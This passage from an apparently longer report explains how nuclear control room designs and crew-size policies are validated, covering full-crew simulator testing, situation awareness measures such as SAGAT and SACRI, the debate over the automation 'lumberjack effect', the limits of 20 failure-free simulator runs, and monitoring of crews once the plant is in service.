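Licensed operators are scarce, so the NRC also runs experiments on novices, using simplified versions of control room tasks. After three such experiments, it tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator to check the findings.

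A part-task trial can show that one display works better than another or that people misread a procedure step, but not how the display performs when the operator is also answering the phone or whether crew members share what they learn.

Some researchers want early tests to count for more. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* argues that repeated evaluation of unfinished designs can form the basis of a safety case for the regulator, and Idaho National Laboratory has described how to spread testing across the whole design process. Early testing finds faults while they are still cheap to fix. But designers often run the trials, and the operators who take part get used to the design, so early trials are a poor substitute for a final test on people new to it.

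### Full crews on a simulator

The final test before operation is integrated validation, in which full crews run realistic scenarios on a simulator of the finished control room. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method for the NRC. Before the test, the company checks that the control room has every display and control the tasks need, and corrects any significant faults.

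The test's usefulness depends largely on the scenarios chosen. In a textbook steam generator tube rupture, radiation alarms on the steam side point to the cause. The manual suggests a harder version in which those radiation monitors have failed, leaving only slight changes in pressure and level that could have other causes. Procedures may help the crew treat the symptoms, but the crew has to work out for itself that a tube has ruptured. The manual also calls for sudden rushes of work after quiet periods, and for situations designed to make people err, to see whether they recover. Companies should not fill the test with scenarios they expect to go well.

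Several rules make it harder for a company to flatter its own design:

- Nobody on the validation team may have worked on the design, although they can work for the same company.
- The participants should be operators like those who will run the plant. Instructors, members of the design organisation and anyone who took part in earlier tests are unsuitable, as are crews chosen because they are good.
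- Participants train until their performance stops improving, but they don't practise the test scenarios.
- Each crew gets a similar mix of scenarios, in a varied order, a precaution missing from NASA's test of delayed communications.
- A different group of people does the trial run.

The company must set its standards before the test. A standard, such as isolating the generator within 8 minutes, might come from an engineering analysis or from how well crews perform at an existing plant. The company also labels each measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. If a crew misses a pass/fail standard, the company must resolve the problem before the design is accepted. Diagnostic measures help explain what went wrong. If time is the only pass/fail measure and awareness is diagnostic, a crew can pass by guessing the right generator and isolating it in time.

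The most useful runs for testing a role policy use the smallest crew the policy allows. The manual also includes normal and maximum crews and shift changes.

Integrated validation is the only test before operation that shows whether the people, procedures and displays work together, but participants know that they are being watched and that something will soon go wrong. Shutting down a simulated reactor also loses nobody any money, so the test lacks the conflict between production and safety. The manual lists this as a limitation to document. It also calls for including fatigue in the test where possible, but a two-hour session can't reproduce the fatigue of working ten quiet nights in a row.

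Regulators find these tests hard to judge. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), five experts ranked integrated validation first among 11 topics, based on importance to regulators and the urgency of guidance. Reviewers of Part 53 applications must also decide what to examine. Under the NRC's 2026 guidance, they draw up a separate plan for each application and may screen out some human factors activities, so the amount of testing they review will vary from plant to plant.

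### Measuring situation awareness

Testers measure a crew's awareness separately from its results, because a crew can do the right thing without understanding the plant, or understand it and act too late.

Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Testers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators about the plant. They then compare the answers with the simulator's own record. Take the failing feedwater pump, in which the controller hides the problem by opening valve B further. The questions and scores might look like this:

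| Level | Question | Operator's answer | Simulator's record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the water level in generator B? | On target | On target | 1 |
| Perception | How far open is valve B, within 5 points? | 60% | 72% | 0 |
| Comprehension | Which feedwater pump, if any, is losing flow? | None | Pump B | 0 |
| Projection | If nobody acts, where will the level be in 10 minutes? | On target | Falling | 0 |

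The operator scores 1 out of 4, or 25 percent, although the one reading that most people would call important was correct.

Researchers at the Halden project in Norway adapted the method for nuclear control rooms in the 1990s, as the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI). Operators think more in trends than in exact figures, so in SACRI they compare readings with the recent past and with normal, and predict where the readings are heading. One question might be, "Compared with a few minutes ago, is valve B further open, less open or the same?"

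The scoring has to allow for guessing. Suppose that 8 of 20 readings have changed and 12 have not. An operator who answers "the same" every time is right on 12 of 20, or 60 percent, without noticing anything. Testers can avoid this by counting hits (changes that the operator noticed) separately from false alarms (changes that the operator imagined). If another operator notices 6 of the 8 changes and imagines 3 among the other 12, the hit rate H is 0.75 and the false alarm rate F is 0.25. A common index, called A′, combines them:

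A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ (4 × H × (1 − F))

A′ = 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.5) ÷ (4 × 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.83

A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

Critics of freezing a simulation to question operators object that it interrupts the work and tests memory. A good operator may forget a valve's position but know where to look it up. Testers can avoid the interruption by measuring behaviour. For example, they can plant a fault, such as a sticking sensor, and time how long the crew takes to mention it or check a second gauge. A slow reaction is hard to interpret, though, because the operator may have seen the fault at once and decided to wait.

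Asking operators to rate their own awareness is the easiest way to measure it but the least reliable, because a crew that is confident but wrong will rate itself highly. The NRC's manual tells companies to compare measures that should agree and, if they don't, to find out why.

### Does more automation make recovery harder?

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had volunteers make route decisions for a car journey with a computer adviser, at levels of automation ranging from none to full. When the adviser failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make their next decision and understood the situation less well than people who had been deciding for themselves.

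In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and described this as a general pattern, the lumberjack effect. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by a measure of how people did, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the measure always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
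|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit for routine work is the strongest result. The evidence on awareness is mixed. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The method was also coarse, because it used only the rank order of the conditions and counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie.

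The paper's best-known recommendation is to keep people involved in choosing actions, because the harm seemed greatest once automation took over that stage. For the six experiments in which it did, the average score for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured it. Those two scored −0.82 and −1, and both came from the Berlin group to which two of the paper's authors belonged, so they are thin evidence for a rule about power plants.

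Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, part of a 2018 exchange. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect from the degree of automation. It found no effect on routine work either, so it may have been unable to detect one.

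For their 2020 study of licensed operators, Jamieson and Skraaning used data from a 2002 experiment at Halden that was not designed to test the lumberjack effect. The crews worked with a computerised procedure system, set to manual or to one of three degrees of automation. Workload and the handling of failures did not change with the degree of automation. Situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

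In a reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The procedure system never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and a system that helps people to manage faults should not make them worse at managing that one.
- The awareness measure asked which readings mattered at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
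- The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, but the paper gave them little weight.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off between routine work and recovery.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. Some of their defence had appeared two years earlier in slides titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018). They pointed out that similar experiments at Halden had detected the expected effects, and that the awareness measure did respond when scenarios changed. The slides also include a second experiment, on a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or the handling of failures.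 Most participants were engineers who worked alone, so this experiment is weak evidence about licensed crews.

The first objection is the most damaging. Dealing with a stuck valve while the procedure system works perfectly is very different from dealing with a procedure system that recommends closing the wrong valve. The Halden result is good evidence that automated procedures need not reduce a trained crew's understanding, but it is not evidence that the crew would catch the procedure system's mistakes.

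The idea of levels of automation has caused trouble in practice too. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had based their written policies on a strict ranking of automation levels. Pilots can combine autopilot functions in many ways, and these combinations did not fit a single ranking. After some experience, several of the airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination.

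Newer experiments test computerised procedures. *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload* (Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of automating procedures for deep-space crews. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) studied workload and trust. Lower workload and greater trust are welcome if the software is right, but they could make a wrong recommendation harder to catch.

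A company can run its own test during integrated validation without waiting for researchers to settle the dispute. It can make its automation fail obviously, by going blank, and quietly, by giving a plausible wrong recommendation. It can then compare how well the crew recovers at the proposed level of automation and at a lower one.

### Twenty runs without a failure

Suppose that a company wants to cut a crew from four to three. The smaller crew completes 20 simulator runs without a failure, and the company presents this as proof. To see how strong the proof is, let p be the true chance that the crew fails a run. The chance of 20 clean runs is then (1 − p)²⁰. The largest p that could still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time is where

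(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14 percent.

So at 95 percent confidence, a perfect record is still compatible with a crew that fails one run in seven. A crew that fails one run in 20 would have a clean record more than a third of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). More runs help, but slowly:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
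| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At two runs a day, 299 runs would take about 30 working weeks.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. If two crews do ten runs each, the company has a sample of only two for judging whether some crews can't cope. Even if both crews succeed in every run, as many as 78 percent of crews could be unable to cope (1 − √0.05, at 95 percent confidence). NuScale's first exercise had this limitation.

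A failure rate of 14 percent applies only when the emergency happens, so it is different from the chance of an accident. If the emergency happens once in 100 years, the crew would fail to handle it about once in 700 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after the crew fails. It may be at a plant that can cool itself without people.

Companies can learn more from the same 20 runs by recording how close the crew came to failing. Suppose the crew isolates the generator in 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes, against a limit of 8. The average is then 2.5 standard deviations inside the limit. If the times follow a bell curve, standard tables for 20 runs give 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of such runs would finish in time. The highest failure rate consistent with the results falls from 14 percent to about 5. But the times may not follow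 a bell curve, because a crew that misdiagnoses the fault may take 20 minutes.

Testers can also make the scenarios harder until both the old crew and the new one begin to fail, since a test that both crews pass completely wouldn't show any difference between them. If the old crew of four copes with two simultaneous faults and the new crew of three does not, the regulator learns that the fourth person was needed to handle both faults at once.

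Some experts doubt that conventional statistics suit such small tests. A collection of papers from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency discusses whether inferential statistics are meaningful here and what might replace them. In its manual, the NRC asks companies to document the statistical and logical basis for their conclusion, and to leave a margin because real performance may vary more than test performance. A reasonable approval of a smaller crew would combine the simulator results with the task analysis and how much delay the plant can tolerate, and would keep the extra person on shift for the first year or two.

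### Watching the plant in service

Under the manual, monitoring starts when the plant first loads fuel. The company doesn't have to repeat the full validation, but it must have enough evidence that staff can still do what they did in the test. Much of this evidence can come from simulator sessions that operators attend anyway. The NRC has a database called SACADA for recording results from training scenarios.

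Trends can reveal a problem well before anyone fails. If the crew's average time to isolate the generator rises from 6 minutes to 6.8, every run may still finish within the 8-minute limit. But the average is now only 1.5 standard deviations below the limit, and if run times follow a bell curve, the expected share of late runs rises from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent.

The control room's ordinary records can also show that the policy isn't working.

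The plant's computer records when each alarm sounded, when someone silenced it and what they did next. If operators silenced the last 50 alarms of one type within seconds and took no action, that alarm no longer protects the plant, and any duty that depends on it needs another trigger.

Suppose operators switched controllers to manual 30 times in a quarter and gave no reason for 24 of them. If those 24 involve one controller and several crews, technicians should examine the controller. If they all come from one crew, someone should ask what that crew knows or has misunderstood. If overrides suddenly drop to zero, someone should also ask why, because people may have stopped checking the software.

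A plant that validated a crew of three has not tested whether two people can do the job. If it runs one person short for 1 percent of the year, it operates with an untested crew size for about 88 hours. Those hours should include time when people were on the roster but away from their posts, as both reactor operators were at Shearon Harris.

Workarounds include handwritten limits taped beside a gauge, private checklists and a second screen that someone set up because the official one is too slow. The manual treats such notes and memory aids as a sign that a design does not fully meet its users' needs. A manager who orders staff to remove workarounds without fixing the cause will lose both the warning and whatever protection they gave.

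All of this depends on crews keeping honest records. If managers punish crews for overriding the automation, crews will soon log fewer overrides, whether or not they make fewer. Comparing the log with the computer's record of switch positions will reveal any overrides they left out.

Monitoring can't show how a crew would handle an accident that has never happened. Ten years without an accident are weak evidence for the same reason that 20 runs without a failure are, and weaker still if the automation did all the work. According to the manual, companies should use whatever comes closest to real emergency conditions, which is usually the simulator.

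The company should decide in advance which results would make it reconsider the policy, as JPL did when it listed the problems that would make Perseverance's team return to timetables. For example, if a reduced crew has two late isolations in a year of simulator training, the company could put the fourth person back on shift until it finds the cause.
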